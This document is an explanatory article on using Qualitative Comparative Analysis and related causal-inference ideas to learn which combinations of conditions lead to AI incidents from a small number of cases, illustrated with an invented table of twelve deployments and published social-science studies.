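# Learning causes of AI failures from a small number of documented incidents

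## What makes it hard to learn causes from a few AI incidents?

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. Broader definitions also include events that nearly caused harm, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between the two as one of the field's unsettled questions. An incident often has several contributing circumstances. For example, a hospital might run a diagnostic model on patients unlike those in its training data, while no clinician reviews the output and a technician has muted the alerts. Any one of these might be harmless alone. An investigator with one or two dozen records of such failures wants to know which combinations of circumstances caused them, and whether the same combinations exist in systems that have not failed yet.

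Researchers in other fields have also faced few events with many possible causes, and some have developed configurational methods for this problem, which search for combinations of conditions linked to an outcome. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced the most widely used one, Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), in *The Comparative Method* (1987) to study events such as revolutions and peasant revolts.

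A *case* is a unit that an investigator compares with others, such as an incident or a deployment. The *outcome* is the result that needs explaining, here usually a serious failure. A *condition* is a feature of a case that may help produce the outcome. A *configuration* is a combination of present and absent conditions.

### Causes that combine and causes that alternate

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs when the condition is present. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025) expresses both as relations between sets. HIV infection is necessary for AIDS, so people with AIDS are a subset of people with HIV. When a condition is sufficient, the cases with the condition are a subset of the cases with the outcome.

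Much of what people ordinarily call a cause is neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) gives the example of a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have set the same house on fire. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot. The short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a working sprinkler were together enough for a fire, and the short circuit was an indispensable part of that combination. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

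The definition has a compact form. Let A be the short circuit and P the fire. Let X stand for everything that has to accompany A, and Y for all the other routes to a fire. Then A is an INUS condition of P if P occurs exactly when

(A and X) or Y

is true, while neither A alone nor X alone is sufficient. The "and" expresses the fact that causes combine, which Ragin calls conjunctural causation. The "or" expresses the fact that they alternate, so that several routes lead to one outcome; the usual term for this is equifinality. Context can even reverse the direction of a cause. Ragin gives the example of changes in living conditions, which make strikes more likely in some political settings and less likely in others.

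Mackie also observed that people can know that A is a cause of this sort without being able to fill in X and Y. An incident report that lists a missing human reviewer as the cause is incomplete in this way. To prevent a repeat, people also need to know what else had to be true for the missing reviewer to matter, and how the same failure could happen with a reviewer in place.

A causal question also assumes a field of comparison, the group within which cases are compared. In Mackie's example, exposure to the influenza virus distinguishes people in the general population who fall ill from those who do not. If everyone in the group was exposed, the cause must be something else, such as a difference in resistance. Similarly, the use of a language model might help explain why some customer-service systems invent refund policies and others do not, but it cannot explain why one chatbot does so and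 another does not if both run on language models. The choice of field therefore determines which *comparison cases* an investigator needs, meaning deployments that could have failed in the same way but did not.

Failure and success need separate explanations. Even if unfamiliar inputs combined with a lack of human review are enough to cause a serious failure, a deployment with human review isn't necessarily safe, because a faulty software update may also cause one. Someone who knew every combination of conditions that leads to failure could work out the conditions for safety by negating them all, but no investigator with twenty cases knows every combination. Rubinson and Ragin add that the processes that prevent an outcome usually differ from those that produce it, and they advise researchers to analyse the absence of an outcome separately.

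### Mill's methods

Discussions of how to compare cases usually start from two methods in John Stuart Mill's 1843 chapter *Of the Four Methods of Experimental Inquiry*. In the method of agreement, an investigator collects cases where the outcome occurred and looks for the one circumstance they all share. In the method of difference, the investigator compares a case where the outcome occurred with a case where it didn't, chosen so that the two differ in only one other circumstance, and attributes the outcome to that circumstance.

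The method of agreement fails when different instances of an effect have different causes, as Mill explained in *A System of Logic*. Suppose that one instance of an effect follows circumstances A, B and C, and another follows A, D and E. The method identifies A as the cause because it is the only circumstance in common, but C may have produced the effect the first time and E the second, with A contributing to neither. Mill thought that many varied instances could overcome this doubt, but that conclusions from only a few had no real value except as suggestions for further inquiry.

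It is just as easy to reject a real cause by mistake. Ragin supposes that either land hunger or the rapid commercialisation of farming can cause a peasant revolt. Some revolts will then happen without land hunger, and others without commercialisation. An investigator who requires a cause to be present in every revolt will reject both real causes.

The method of difference is more reliable. If A, B and C together produce the effect, and B and C without A do not, then A was at least a necessary part of the cause on that occasion. Mill was right that this inference holds even when other causes can produce the same effect. But if the outcome is the same with and without A, A may still be a cause in other settings. A may work only in combination with B, and B may be absent from the comparison. Or a second set of conditions, sufficient to cause the failure without A, may be present in both cases.

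The method also needs two cases that match in every relevant respect but one, and records of real events rarely contain such a pair. Ragin gives an example with six invented regions and four possible causes of revolt. The region with none of the four conditions and the region with all four both stay quiet. The other four regions each have exactly two conditions, in different pairings, and all revolt. Every pair of regions differs on at least two conditions, so no comparison isolates one. The quiet region with all four conditions also rules out the simple explanation that any two are enough to cause a revolt. An experimenter would create the missing combinations, using eight groups for three treatments or sixteen for four. A developer with good logs can sometimes do something similar by rerunning a system with one setting changed, but nobody can rerun that night at the hospital with different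 staffing.

In such situations, Mill fell back on the indirect method of difference, also called the joint method. The investigator checks that all cases with the outcome have A and that all cases without it lack A. Mill held that alternative causes cannot disturb the result, while Ragin held that they severely weaken the method. These positions are compatible because they apply to different situations. If the pattern holds perfectly and the cases agree in nothing else, A is the only cause. If two independent causes can each produce the outcome, the pattern holds for neither, and the investigator wrongly rejects both.

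Combined causes create a different problem, because an investigator can miss one of them. Suppose revolts require both land hunger and commercialised farming, and land hunger occurs only where farming has already commercialised. Land hunger then matches revolt perfectly. Some regions without revolts have commercialised farming but no land hunger, so an investigator who already suspects land hunger will dismiss commercialisation, even though revolts also require it.

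Case-by-case comparison also becomes unwieldy as the number of cases and conditions grows. Twenty cases make 190 pairs, and eight yes-or-no conditions make 256 possible configurations. A careful analyst has reason to consider the configurations that never occurred as well as the ones that did.

### The arithmetic of interactions

The standard response to too many comparisons is regression, a family of statistical models used to estimate how much each variable changes an outcome while holding the others fixed. The simplest regression with four yes-or-no conditions has five parameters (numbers estimated from the data), a baseline and one effect per condition. Twenty cases might support rough estimates of five numbers. But this form of regression assumes that each condition adds the same amount regardless of the others. That assumption fails for Mackie's fire, because the short circuit adds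 nothing where the sprinkler works.

To let conditions combine freely, the analyst has to add interaction terms, one for every pair, every triple and the full set of four. The count is then:

1 baseline + 4 single effects + 6 pairs + 4 triples + 1 set of four = 16 parameters

Sixteen is also the number of configurations that four yes-or-no conditions can form (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). The numbers match because a model with all its interactions amounts to a separate failure rate for each configuration. If twenty cases covered all sixteen, at least twelve configurations would contain exactly one case, and a failure rate from one case can only be 0 or 100 per cent. The model would fit those cases perfectly, but there would be no way to tell whether they reflected a regularity or chance.

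Twenty cases are unlikely to cover all sixteen configurations. If each case fell into a configuration at random, with equal chances, an average of 16 × (15/16)²⁰, or about 4.4, configurations would be empty. If even one is empty, the data cannot determine all sixteen parameters. Real deployments tend to leave more configurations empty than random assignment would, because organisations that skip one safeguard tend to skip others, so their cases concentrate in a few configurations. Adding a fifth condition doubles the number of configurations to 32.

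An investigator does not have to estimate all sixteen parameters. One option is to keep two or three interactions and set the rest to zero, and another is to use a model that pulls weakly supported estimates towards zero. Both are reasonable, but they settle by assumption much of what the investigator wanted to learn about which conditions work together. Changing the method does not fix the shortage of evidence, because any technique that covers every combination still has only twenty cases for sixteen configurations.

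### Where configurational methods come from

Ragin developed QCA after working with these interaction terms. In 1975 he and Daniel Chirot published a statistical study of the Romanian peasant revolt of 1907, which found that the intensity of the rebellion depended on the combination of peasant traditionalism and market forces. In *Introduction to the 2014 Edition*, Ragin (2014) recalled the years of frustration he then spent trying to extend such models to combinations of four, five or six conditions. The results changed with the scales he used to measure the variables. The interaction terms correlated so strongly with their own components that researchers could often choose which effects to report. He gave up on the project and returned to books he had read as an adolescent on set theory, switching circuits and Boolean algebra, the algebra of statements that are either true or false.

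Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) treats each case as a combination of conditions. It groups cases with the same combination into one row of a table, then uses logical simplification to remove conditions that make no difference within a given combination. QCA identifies which combinations regularly occur with the outcome, and there can be more than one, whereas regression estimates how much a condition adds on average.

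A claim that certain conditions lead to an outcome also lacks the symmetry of a correlation. Ragin's example is the claim that developed countries are democratic. Poor democracies weaken the correlation between development and democracy, but they don't contradict the claim, because it is only about developed countries. Similarly, failures that came about in other ways don't contradict a claim that a certain combination of conditions leads to AI failures.

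Rubinson and Ragin recommend QCA especially for studies of 10 to 50 cases, which are too many for a researcher to keep in mind at once and often too few for conventional statistics. They advise researchers who want the separate effect of one condition to use another technique, and they say QCA is no substitute for regression in small samples. They also describe QCA as a descriptive technique. It can show that a combination of conditions accompanies an outcome, but researchers have to study the individual cases to learn why.

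Reading incidents one at a time is still important. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish causal analysis of a single incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from analysis of many incidents, which looks for patterns and recurring contributors. Analysis of a single incident can trace how a misread request led to harm, but it cannot show how common the same circumstances are where nothing went wrong. Careful investigators may correctly attribute each of ten incidents to missing human review, even though review was missing just as often in deployments that ran for years without trouble. Comparing the incidents with those deployments would show that missing review is not enough by itself to cause harm, and might show which other factors have to be present. Investigators would still need the ten incident reports to learn how those factors combined to cause harm.

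## How does Qualitative Comparative Analysis find combinations of conditions?

QCA sorts cases into a table by their combination of conditions and then simplifies the table. The steps usually follow the same order, though Rubinson and Ragin expect researchers to move back and forth between them as they learn more about their cases.

The running example is an invented set of twelve AI deployments. Five had a serious failure and seven did not. The analyst considers three conditions:

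- A: the system acts without a person approving each action.
- N: the system runs in a setting that its tests did not cover.
- M: nobody monitors the system.

Each deployment has a three-digit code in the order A-N-M. A deployment with the code 110 acts without approval in an untested setting, but someone monitors it.

### Choosing the cases and conditions

The analyst starts by choosing an outcome, because QCA is used to find what led to a given effect. The analyst then looks for cases in which that outcome was possible, whether or not it happened. A study of mistaken payments, for example, would leave out systems that cannot make payments, because they provide no evidence about what causes the mistakes.

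*Avoiding Common Errors in QCA* (Rubinson, Gerrits and colleagues, 2024) lists omitting cases without the outcome as a common error. For researchers who have only cases with the outcome, it suggests a related method called analytic induction.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as one case. *QCA in a Nutshell* (Oana, Schneider and Thomann, 2021) explains the method with Tina Freyburg and Lisa Garbe's study of why governments in sub-Saharan Africa shut down the internet during elections. The study covers 33 elections between 2014 and 2016, ten of which had a shutdown. Each case is an election rather than a country, so Benin appears twice. An analyst of AI failures similarly has to choose whether a case is a model, a deployment or a single event.

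Conditions should come from theory and earlier findings. Most studies use three to seven, because adding more spreads the cases too thinly across the possible configurations. Freyburg and Garbe used three conditions, which were state ownership of an internet provider, autocratic government, and electoral violence. A feature that all twelve deployments shared, such as the use of a language model, would belong in the description of the sample and not among the conditions.

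Researchers may also leave a condition out of the analysis because some cases lack information on it. Rubinson and Ragin analysed interviews with 39 Mexican women whom US authorities had sent back across the border, to find out which of them intended to cross again. They left out income because including it would have meant dropping seven more cases.

### Calibration

Calibration means setting the rules that turn evidence about a case into set membership. In a crisp set, a case is either a member (1) or not (0). For example, Freyburg and Garbe put an election in the "state ownership" set if the state held more than 51 per cent of the shares in at least one of the country's internet providers.

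The dividing line should come from knowledge of the subject rather than the spread of the data. Mello (2023), in *Qualitative comparative analysis*, suggests the UN poverty line as a criterion for calling a country poor. Rubinson and colleagues warn against using the sample average, since people with above-average incomes aren't necessarily rich. Likewise, a deployment might have more monitoring than most others in the sample and still have too little to catch a failure.

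They also point out that the negation of a set is only its absence, so "not rich" includes people in the middle as well as the poor. In the example, "not M" covers everything from round-the-clock supervision to an engineer reading the logs once a week, unless the analyst writes a stricter rule. N needs careful definition too. If a developer tested a medical model on adults and a hospital uses it for seventeen-year-olds, two coders could reasonably disagree about whether the tests covered that setting. Rubinson and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the reason for each threshold along with its value.

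### Testing for necessary conditions

Once the codes are in place, the analyst checks whether any condition is necessary for the outcome. Real data rarely fit a set relation perfectly, so Ragin proposed two measures of fit in *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006). Consistency measures how closely the data match the claimed relation, and coverage measures how much the relation matters in practice. With crisp sets, the measures for a necessary condition are:

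consistency = failures with the condition ÷ all failures

coverage = failures with the condition ÷ all deployments with the condition

N is present in all five failures and in eight deployments overall, so its consistency is 5/5, or 1.0, and its coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. A is present in three of the five failures and M in two, which gives them consistencies of 0.6 and 0.4. The conventional minimum consistency for a necessary condition is 0.9, so only N qualifies. In the study of border crossing, no condition reached 0.9. The closest was having strong ties to the United States, at 0.85.

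Coverage helps identify trivial necessary conditions. Ragin's example is that almost all heroin addicts in the United States once drank milk. The consistency is nearly perfect, but the coverage is tiny because so many other people drank milk. Condition N is more informative because four of the twelve deployments ran in settings that their tests had covered, and none of the four failed.

A necessary condition is useful for prevention because removing it prevents the outcome, whatever other conditions are present. If the pattern in the example held more widely, keeping systems out of untested settings would prevent all failures of this kind, even if nobody understood the rest of the mechanism.

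### Building the truth table

The truth table has one row for each possible configuration. With three conditions there are eight rows.

| A | N | M | Deployments | Failures | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
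| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The table tests for sufficiency, so the two measures exchange denominators:

consistency = failures with the combination ÷ all deployments with the combination

coverage = failures with the combination ÷ all failures

The fraction 0.625 is both the coverage of N as a necessary condition and the consistency of N as a sufficient one. It is too low for sufficiency, so an untested setting alone does not reliably lead to failure. Ragin advises researchers to establish consistency before they calculate coverage, because the coverage of a relation that doesn't hold is meaningless.

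The analyst then chooses the lowest consistency at which a row counts as leading to the outcome. Ragin wrote that below 0.75 it is hard to maintain that a subset relation exists, and Mello gives the same figure as the conventional minimum. Rubinson and colleagues say that most reviewers now expect at least 0.8 but accept lower values with good justification. Rubinson and Ragin recommend 0.75 for data on individual people and 0.8 for larger units, and note that small studies of larger units often use 0.9 or more. The example uses 0.75, which is lenient. Row 110 only just passes, and a later section considers what happens when it does not.

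A high consistency can also rest on very few cases. Ragin thought most social scientists would find 17 failures out of 20 more convincing than three out of three. He compared both with a benchmark of 65 per cent. If each case had a 65 per cent chance of the outcome, three cases would all show it about 27 per cent of the time by luck alone. For two cases, as in row 011, the figure is about 42 per cent, so that row's perfect score is weak evidence by itself.

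### Resolving contradictory rows

A row is contradictory if some of its cases have the outcome and others do not. Row 110 is contradictory because three of its deployments failed and one did not. Analysts using QCA expect similar cases to behave similarly, so they try to find out what made the fourth deployment different.

Rubinson and Ragin give three possible explanations for a contradiction. The analyst may have misclassified the case, the table may lack an important condition, or the difference may be random. If it is random, the analyst can accept that the combination is almost always sufficient. TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, a briefing for evaluators of education programmes, adds that moving the threshold that separates 0 from 1 for a condition can also resolve a contradiction.

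Suppose the records show that staff could undo any of the fourth system's actions within an hour. The analyst could then add a condition for actions that are hard to reverse. This would remove the contradiction, but the table would grow from eight rows to sixteen, with still only twelve deployments to fill them. Almost any two cases differ in some way, so the analyst needs a reason to think reversibility matters other than that it separates this case from the other three.

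### Minimising the table

To minimise the table, the software looks for two rows that both lead to the outcome and differ in only one condition. Mello gives the simplest case. If "A and B" leads to the outcome and "A and not B" does too, then B is irrelevant when A is present:

(A and B) or (A and not B) = A

The elections show the procedure better than the deployments, because all eight of their rows have cases.

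| State-owned provider | Violence | Autocracy | Elections | Shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Four rows lead to a shutdown. The rows 010 and 011 differ only in autocracy, so they combine into "violence and no state-owned provider". The rows 101 and 111 differ only in violence, so they combine into "state-owned provider and autocracy". The rows 011 and 111 also form a pair, "violence and autocracy", but the other two combinations already account for both rows. The software drops this redundant combination, which leaves:

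(state-owned provider and autocracy) or (violence and no state-owned provider)

The combination with a state-owned provider accounts for six of the ten shutdowns, and the combination with violence accounts for the other four. In autocracies, violence is irrelevant if the state owns a provider but essential if it doesn't. Pairing rows removes a condition only where it makes no difference, whereas Mill's method of agreement would discard violence altogether.

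In the deployment example, the rows 110 and 011 lead to failure. They differ in both A and M, so they cannot form a pair, and the result is simply the two rows:

(A and N and not M) or (not A and N and M)

This is the conservative solution, which relies on no assumptions about rows without cases. Its two combinations have coverages of 0.6 and 0.4. Together they account for all five failures, with a consistency of 5/6, or about 0.83.

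The evidence is stronger for some parts of this solution than for others. Two deployments with the code 011 failed, while the two with 010 and the two with 001 did not. Therefore, when a person approves each action, an untested setting and a lack of monitoring each make a difference. The same kind of comparison supports A, since three of the four deployments with the code 110 failed and neither of those with 010 did. But the "not M" in the first combination does not show that monitoring contributes to failure. It remains only because no deployment had all three conditions. The next section covers what an analyst may assume about such empty rows.

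### Explaining the absence of failure

A separate analysis identifies combinations that lead to the absence of the outcome. In the example, no deployments failed in the rows 010, 001 and 000. The rows 010 and 000 combine into "not A and not M", and the rows 001 and 000 combine into "not A and not N". Deployments in which a person approved each action therefore avoided failure if someone monitored them or if their tests had covered the setting. These two combinations account for six of the seven deployments without a failure. The solution provides no information about systems that act without approval, because all four of those are in the row 110.

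Elections without a shutdown had either no state-owned provider and no violence, or a state-owned provider and no autocracy. This is the logical negation of the result for shutdowns, although Oana and colleagues present it as an example of asymmetry between the explanations of an event and of its absence. The two results are always negations of each other when every row has cases and no row is contradictory. A separate analysis of the absence adds most when some rows are empty or mixed, as in the deployment example.

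### Returning to the cases

The analyst then goes back to the cases to find out how each combination could have produced the outcome. Freyburg and Garbe examined the Republic of Congo and Uganda, where private companies had shut down the internet and their motive was less obvious than a state-owned provider's would be. In the deployment example, the analyst would ask how the two deployments coded 011 failed even though a person approved every action. Perhaps the reviewers couldn't judge requests from an unfamiliar setting, and nobody was watching for a pattern of bad approvals. The case files might support this explanation or rule it out.

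Low coverage is another reason to revise the analysis. In their first analysis of women's intentions to cross the border again, Rubinson and Ragin found one combination: little education, no job, strong ties to the United States and substantial experience of crossing. Its consistency was 0.99, but its coverage was only 0.27, so most of the women who intended to cross again had other reasons. They then added two conditions about the difficulty of the last crossing. Six rows passed the threshold in the new table, and the intermediate solution contained four combinations.

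### Fuzzy sets

Many conditions are matters of degree, so a fuzzy set allows membership scores between 0 and 1. The researcher calibrates these scores with three anchors, which mark full non-membership, the crossover point and full membership. The crossover point has a score of 0.5, and a case that scores above it is more in the set than out of it. For example, the software manual *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2024) describes a data set that uses a democracy index from 0 to 10, with anchors at 2 for full non-membership, 7 for the crossover and 9.5 for full membership.

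The so-called direct method fits a smooth curve to the anchors. For an index value *x*, it is approximately:

z = 3 × (x − crossover) ÷ (distance from the crossover to the outer anchor on the same side)

membership = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A country with an index of 8 has z = 3 × 1/2.5 = 1.2 and a membership of about 0.77. A country with an index of 6 has z = 3 × (−1)/5 = −0.6 and a membership of about 0.35. Membership is about 0.95 at the upper anchor and about 0.05 at the lower anchor.

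Researchers can also assign scores with written rules, which suits evidence from interviews or reports. Rubinson and Ragin gave a woman 1.0 for strong ties to the United States if she considered it home and had lived there for at least six years. She received 0.8 if she had lived there for at least two years, or for less time but had family at her destination. She received 0.6 if she had only a shorter stay or only family at her destination, and 0 if she had neither.

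A case's membership in a combination is its lowest score among the parts, and its membership in the negation of a set is 1 minus its score in that set. Suppose a deployment scores 0.8 on A, 0.7 on N and 0.4 on M. Its membership in "A and N and not M" is 0.6, the lowest of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. This is the only row in which the deployment scores above 0.5. A deployment that scores exactly 0.5 on any condition belongs to no row, so Rubinson and colleagues advise against giving that score.

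Let X be a case's membership in the combination and Y its membership in the outcome. For a sufficient combination, the measures become:

consistency = Σ min(X, Y) ÷ Σ X

coverage = Σ min(X, Y) ÷ Σ Y

The symbol Σ means the sum over all cases, and min(X, Y) is the smaller of the two scores. For a necessary condition, the formulas again swap denominators. When every score is 0 or 1, the formulas give the same proportions as the crisp versions.

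Ragin illustrates the consistency formula with twelve invented countries. At first X never exceeds Y, and the sum of X is 4.7, so the consistency is 4.7/4.7, or 1. He then raises X from 0.7 to 1.0 in a country where Y is 0.9, and the consistency falls slightly, to 4.9/5.0, or 0.98. If that country's Y were 0.3, the consistency would be 4.3/5.0, or 0.86. Large violations therefore lower the consistency more than near misses do.

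### Do fuzzy scores add anything?

Rubinson and Ragin prefer fuzzy sets where the evidence allows them, because fuzzy sets preserve more information. Rutten (2025), in *Making degreeness count in QCA*, objects that minimising the truth table doesn't use this information. Each case goes into a row according to whether each of its scores is above or below 0.5, and minimisation treats every condition in that row as either present or absent. In the example above, the deployment would stay in the same row if its score on A were 0.6 or 0.95 instead of 0.8.

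The scores do affect consistency, so they help determine which rows pass the threshold. Rutten sees a problem here too, because fuzzy consistency uses every case, including those that mostly lack the combination. Suppose only one deployment belongs to a row, with a membership of 0.6, and it scores 0.4 on failure, so on balance it did not fail. Ten other deployments each have a membership of 0.2 in the row and score at least 0.2 on failure. The consistency is (0.4 + 10 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 + 10 × 0.2), or about 0.92. The row passes easily, although the only deployment that belongs to it is a counterexample. With crisp sets, the consistency would be 0.

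Rohlfing (2020), in *The choice between crisp and fuzzy sets in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, recalculated 267 truth-table rows from ten published studies using both kinds of set. He found that 86 rows reached a consistency of 0.75 only with fuzzy sets, while four did so only with crisp sets. Fuzzy sets were therefore usually the more lenient choice in these studies, although some methodologists had argued that they provide a stricter test. Rohlfing stresses that which kind is more lenient depends on how the cases are distributed. He also mentions a newer requirement that at least one case should clearly have both the combination and the outcome, which would exclude the row in the previous paragraph.

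Rutten proposes replacing the numbers with ordered verbal labels, such as "somewhat", "moderately", "considerably" and "very". The analyst would choose a dividing line between two labels, run a crisp analysis, and perhaps repeat it with a higher or lower line. This avoids the false precision of treating a step from 0.1 to 0.2 as equal to one from 0.7 to 0.8. However, two nearly identical cases on either side of the line would count as complete opposites, the problem that fuzzy scores were meant to reduce.

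### Strengths of the method

QCA can reveal causes that disappear when an analyst looks at conditions one at a time. In the twelve deployments, among systems that needed a person's approval and ran in untested settings, both unmonitored ones failed and neither monitored one did. When monitoring is considered alone, it seems to matter little, since two of the four unmonitored systems failed (50 per cent), compared with three of the eight monitored ones (38 per cent). QCA shows the difference that monitoring made in the first group, as well as a separate route to failure through systems that act without approval.

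The method also makes disagreements easy to locate. A reader who thinks that checking the logs once a week doesn't count as monitoring can change the relevant codes and rerun the analysis. They can also change the consistency threshold or the choice of conditions. In a narrative comparison of twelve failures and near relatives, such decisions are often implicit, so readers can't easily see how much the conclusions depend on them.

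Finally, analysts can use QCA to decide which cases to reread and what to look for in them. In the example table, they would reread the one deployment with the code 110 that did not fail, and examine the contrast between the codes 011 and 010. This only works if there is enough information to answer the questions that come up. TASO estimates that an evaluation takes three months if the data are ready and six if they need cleaning and clarifying, and it warns against using QCA where evaluators have a limited understanding of their cases.

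## What can be concluded when many combinations were never observed?

Three of the eight rows in the deployment table are empty because every system in the sample that acted without approval ran in an untested setting and had someone monitoring it. The table has no evidence about how such systems perform in tested settings or without monitoring. An empty row is called a *logical remainder*, and the lack of variety that leaves rows empty is called *limited diversity*. Some researchers also count a row as a remainder if it has too few cases to trust.

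With k yes-or-no conditions, a truth table has 2ᵏ rows. Six conditions make 64 rows, and twenty cases can fill at most twenty of them, so at least 44 stay empty. The combination in each empty row might or might not have led to the outcome, so the three empty rows in the deployment table allow 2³ = 8 possible sets of outcomes, and 44 empty rows allow about 17.6 trillion.

Some rows are empty because the combination cannot exist. A standard example is the row for pregnant men in a study of thrombosis. Cooper and Glaesser (2016), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, advise researchers to decide first whether a missing combination is impossible or merely absent from their data. All three missing kinds of deployment could exist.

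### Three solutions from one table

The conservative solution in the previous section used only the rows with cases. For the *parsimonious solution*, the software assumes whichever outcomes in the empty rows make the answer shortest. Here it assumes that systems in all three empty rows would have failed. Rows 110 and 111 then combine into "A and N", and rows 100 and 101 into "A and not N". These differ only in N, so they reduce to A. Rows 011 and 111 combine into "N and M".

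For the *intermediate solution*, the analyst allows only assumptions that fit existing knowledge. If the analyst expects each of the three conditions to promote failure, the software may treat row 111 as a failure, but not rows 100 and 101.

| Solution | Empty rows assumed to fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | none | (A and N and not M) or (not A and N and M) |
| Intermediate | 111 | (A and N) or (N and M) |
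| Parsimonious | 111, 101, 100 | A or (N and M) |

All three solutions pick out the same six deployments, five of which failed. They therefore have the same consistency (0.83) and coverage (1.0), so the analyst cannot use these measures of fit to choose between them.

The choice of solution affects how a developer would try to prevent these failures. N appears in both parts of the intermediate solution, so a developer who relied on that solution would expect to prevent them by testing systems in the settings where they will run. One who relied on the parsimonious solution would expect systems that act without approval to fail even in well-tested settings, and might spend the testing budget on human reviewers instead. But the claim that A alone is enough for failure depends on rows 100 and 101, which describe deployments that nobody observed.

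The conservative solution can also mislead. Cooper and Glaesser report Ragin's point that this solution in effect treats every empty row as one without the outcome. Someone who read it as a full list of dangerous combinations would conclude that a system with no approval, no relevant tests and no monitoring is safe.

### Easy and difficult counterfactuals

An assumption about an empty row is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in a case that did not occur. Ragin's distinction between easy and difficult counterfactuals is clearest in a real data set. Olav Schram Stokke studied ten attempts to shame governments or fishing fleets into better conduct, by exposing their practices to third parties whose opinion mattered to them. The attempts concerned cod in the Barents Sea and the Northwest Atlantic, and krill in the Southern Ocean. Stokke used five conditions:

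- Advice: the critics could cite the scientific advisers of the international fisheries regime.
- Commitment: the conduct broke a conservation measure that the regime had adopted.
- Future deals: the target needed new agreements under the regime, and ignoring the criticism would put them at risk.
- Inconvenience: the change that the critics wanted was inconvenient for the target.
- Domestic cost: refusing to change would be politically costly at home.

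| Advice | Commitment | Future deals | Inconvenience | Domestic cost | Cases | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

Only eight of the 32 possible rows have cases, and six of those have just one. One combination in the conservative solution is "advice and future deals and inconvenience and domestic cost", which, taken literally, suggests that inconvenience helps shaming to succeed. Ragin argued that it obviously does not, so if shaming worked on a target that found the change inconvenient, it would also have worked had the change not been inconvenient. This is an easy counterfactual because it only removes an obstacle, and it lets the analyst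 drop inconvenience from the combination.

A difficult counterfactual takes away something that the analyst expects to help. For example, the analyst would have to assume that shaming could succeed even if the critics had no scientific advice to cite. The parsimonious solution needs many such assumptions:

(no inconvenience) or (future deals and domestic cost)

The software reaches it by assuming success in 16 empty rows, ten of which lack advice. The intermediate solution keeps advice in both parts:

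(advice and no inconvenience) or (advice and future deals and domestic cost)

In the deployment example, row 111 is the easy counterfactual. If systems without approval tend to fail in untested settings even when someone monitors them, they would presumably fail without monitoring too. Rows 100 and 101 are difficult counterfactuals, because the analyst would have to assume that systems fail even in settings the tests covered.

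An easy counterfactual is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Perhaps companies give unmonitored systems only trivial tasks, in which case systems in row 111 might rarely cause serious harm. Rubinson and Ragin therefore prefer the intermediate solution when earlier research supports clear expectations, and the conservative one otherwise. They also consider it standard practice to report the parsimonious solution together with at least one of the others.

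Their own study of border crossing shows why they distrust the parsimonious solution by itself. That solution had seven combinations, compared with four in the intermediate solution, and three of the seven accounted only for women whom other combinations also covered. Two combinations omitted strong ties to the United States, although this condition was close to necessary and appeared in every combination of the other two solutions.

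### Enhanced Standard Analysis

Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann proposed a stricter rule for assumptions, called Enhanced Standard Analysis. The analyst first tests for necessary conditions. If an unobserved combination lacks one of them, the analyst may not assume that it would have produced the outcome. The analyst also excludes impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man.

In Stokke's data, all five successes had advice. If advice is necessary, the ten assumptions that cases without it would succeed are incoherent. Removing them gives the same result as Ragin's intermediate solution. In the deployment example, all five failures occurred in untested settings, so N counts as necessary. The rule then excludes the assumptions of failure in rows 100 and 101 and leaves only the one in row 111, which again gives "(A and N) or (N and M)". The analyst gets this answer without any theory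 about whether approval or monitoring helps.

Cooper and Glaesser object that the rule leads to firm conclusions from weak evidence. Of the 16 possible combinations without advice, only one occurs in Stokke's data, so there is little evidence on whether shaming can work without advice. They argue that the analyst needs no assumptions about the missing combinations if they cannot exist, and that if they can, one of them might show that the supposedly necessary condition is not necessary. The deployments have the same problem, since N looks necessary partly because the sample has no systems that acted without approval in a tested setting.

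The rule can also lead to a contradiction. All five failed attempts at shaming involved an inconvenient change, so by the rule inconvenience is necessary for failure, and shaming always succeeds when the change is convenient. But if advice is necessary for success, shaming always fails without it. An attempt without advice that asks for a convenient change would then have to both succeed and fail. The analyst can avoid the contradiction only by declaring all eight such combinations impossible, and Cooper and Glaesser see no obvious reason why they should be.

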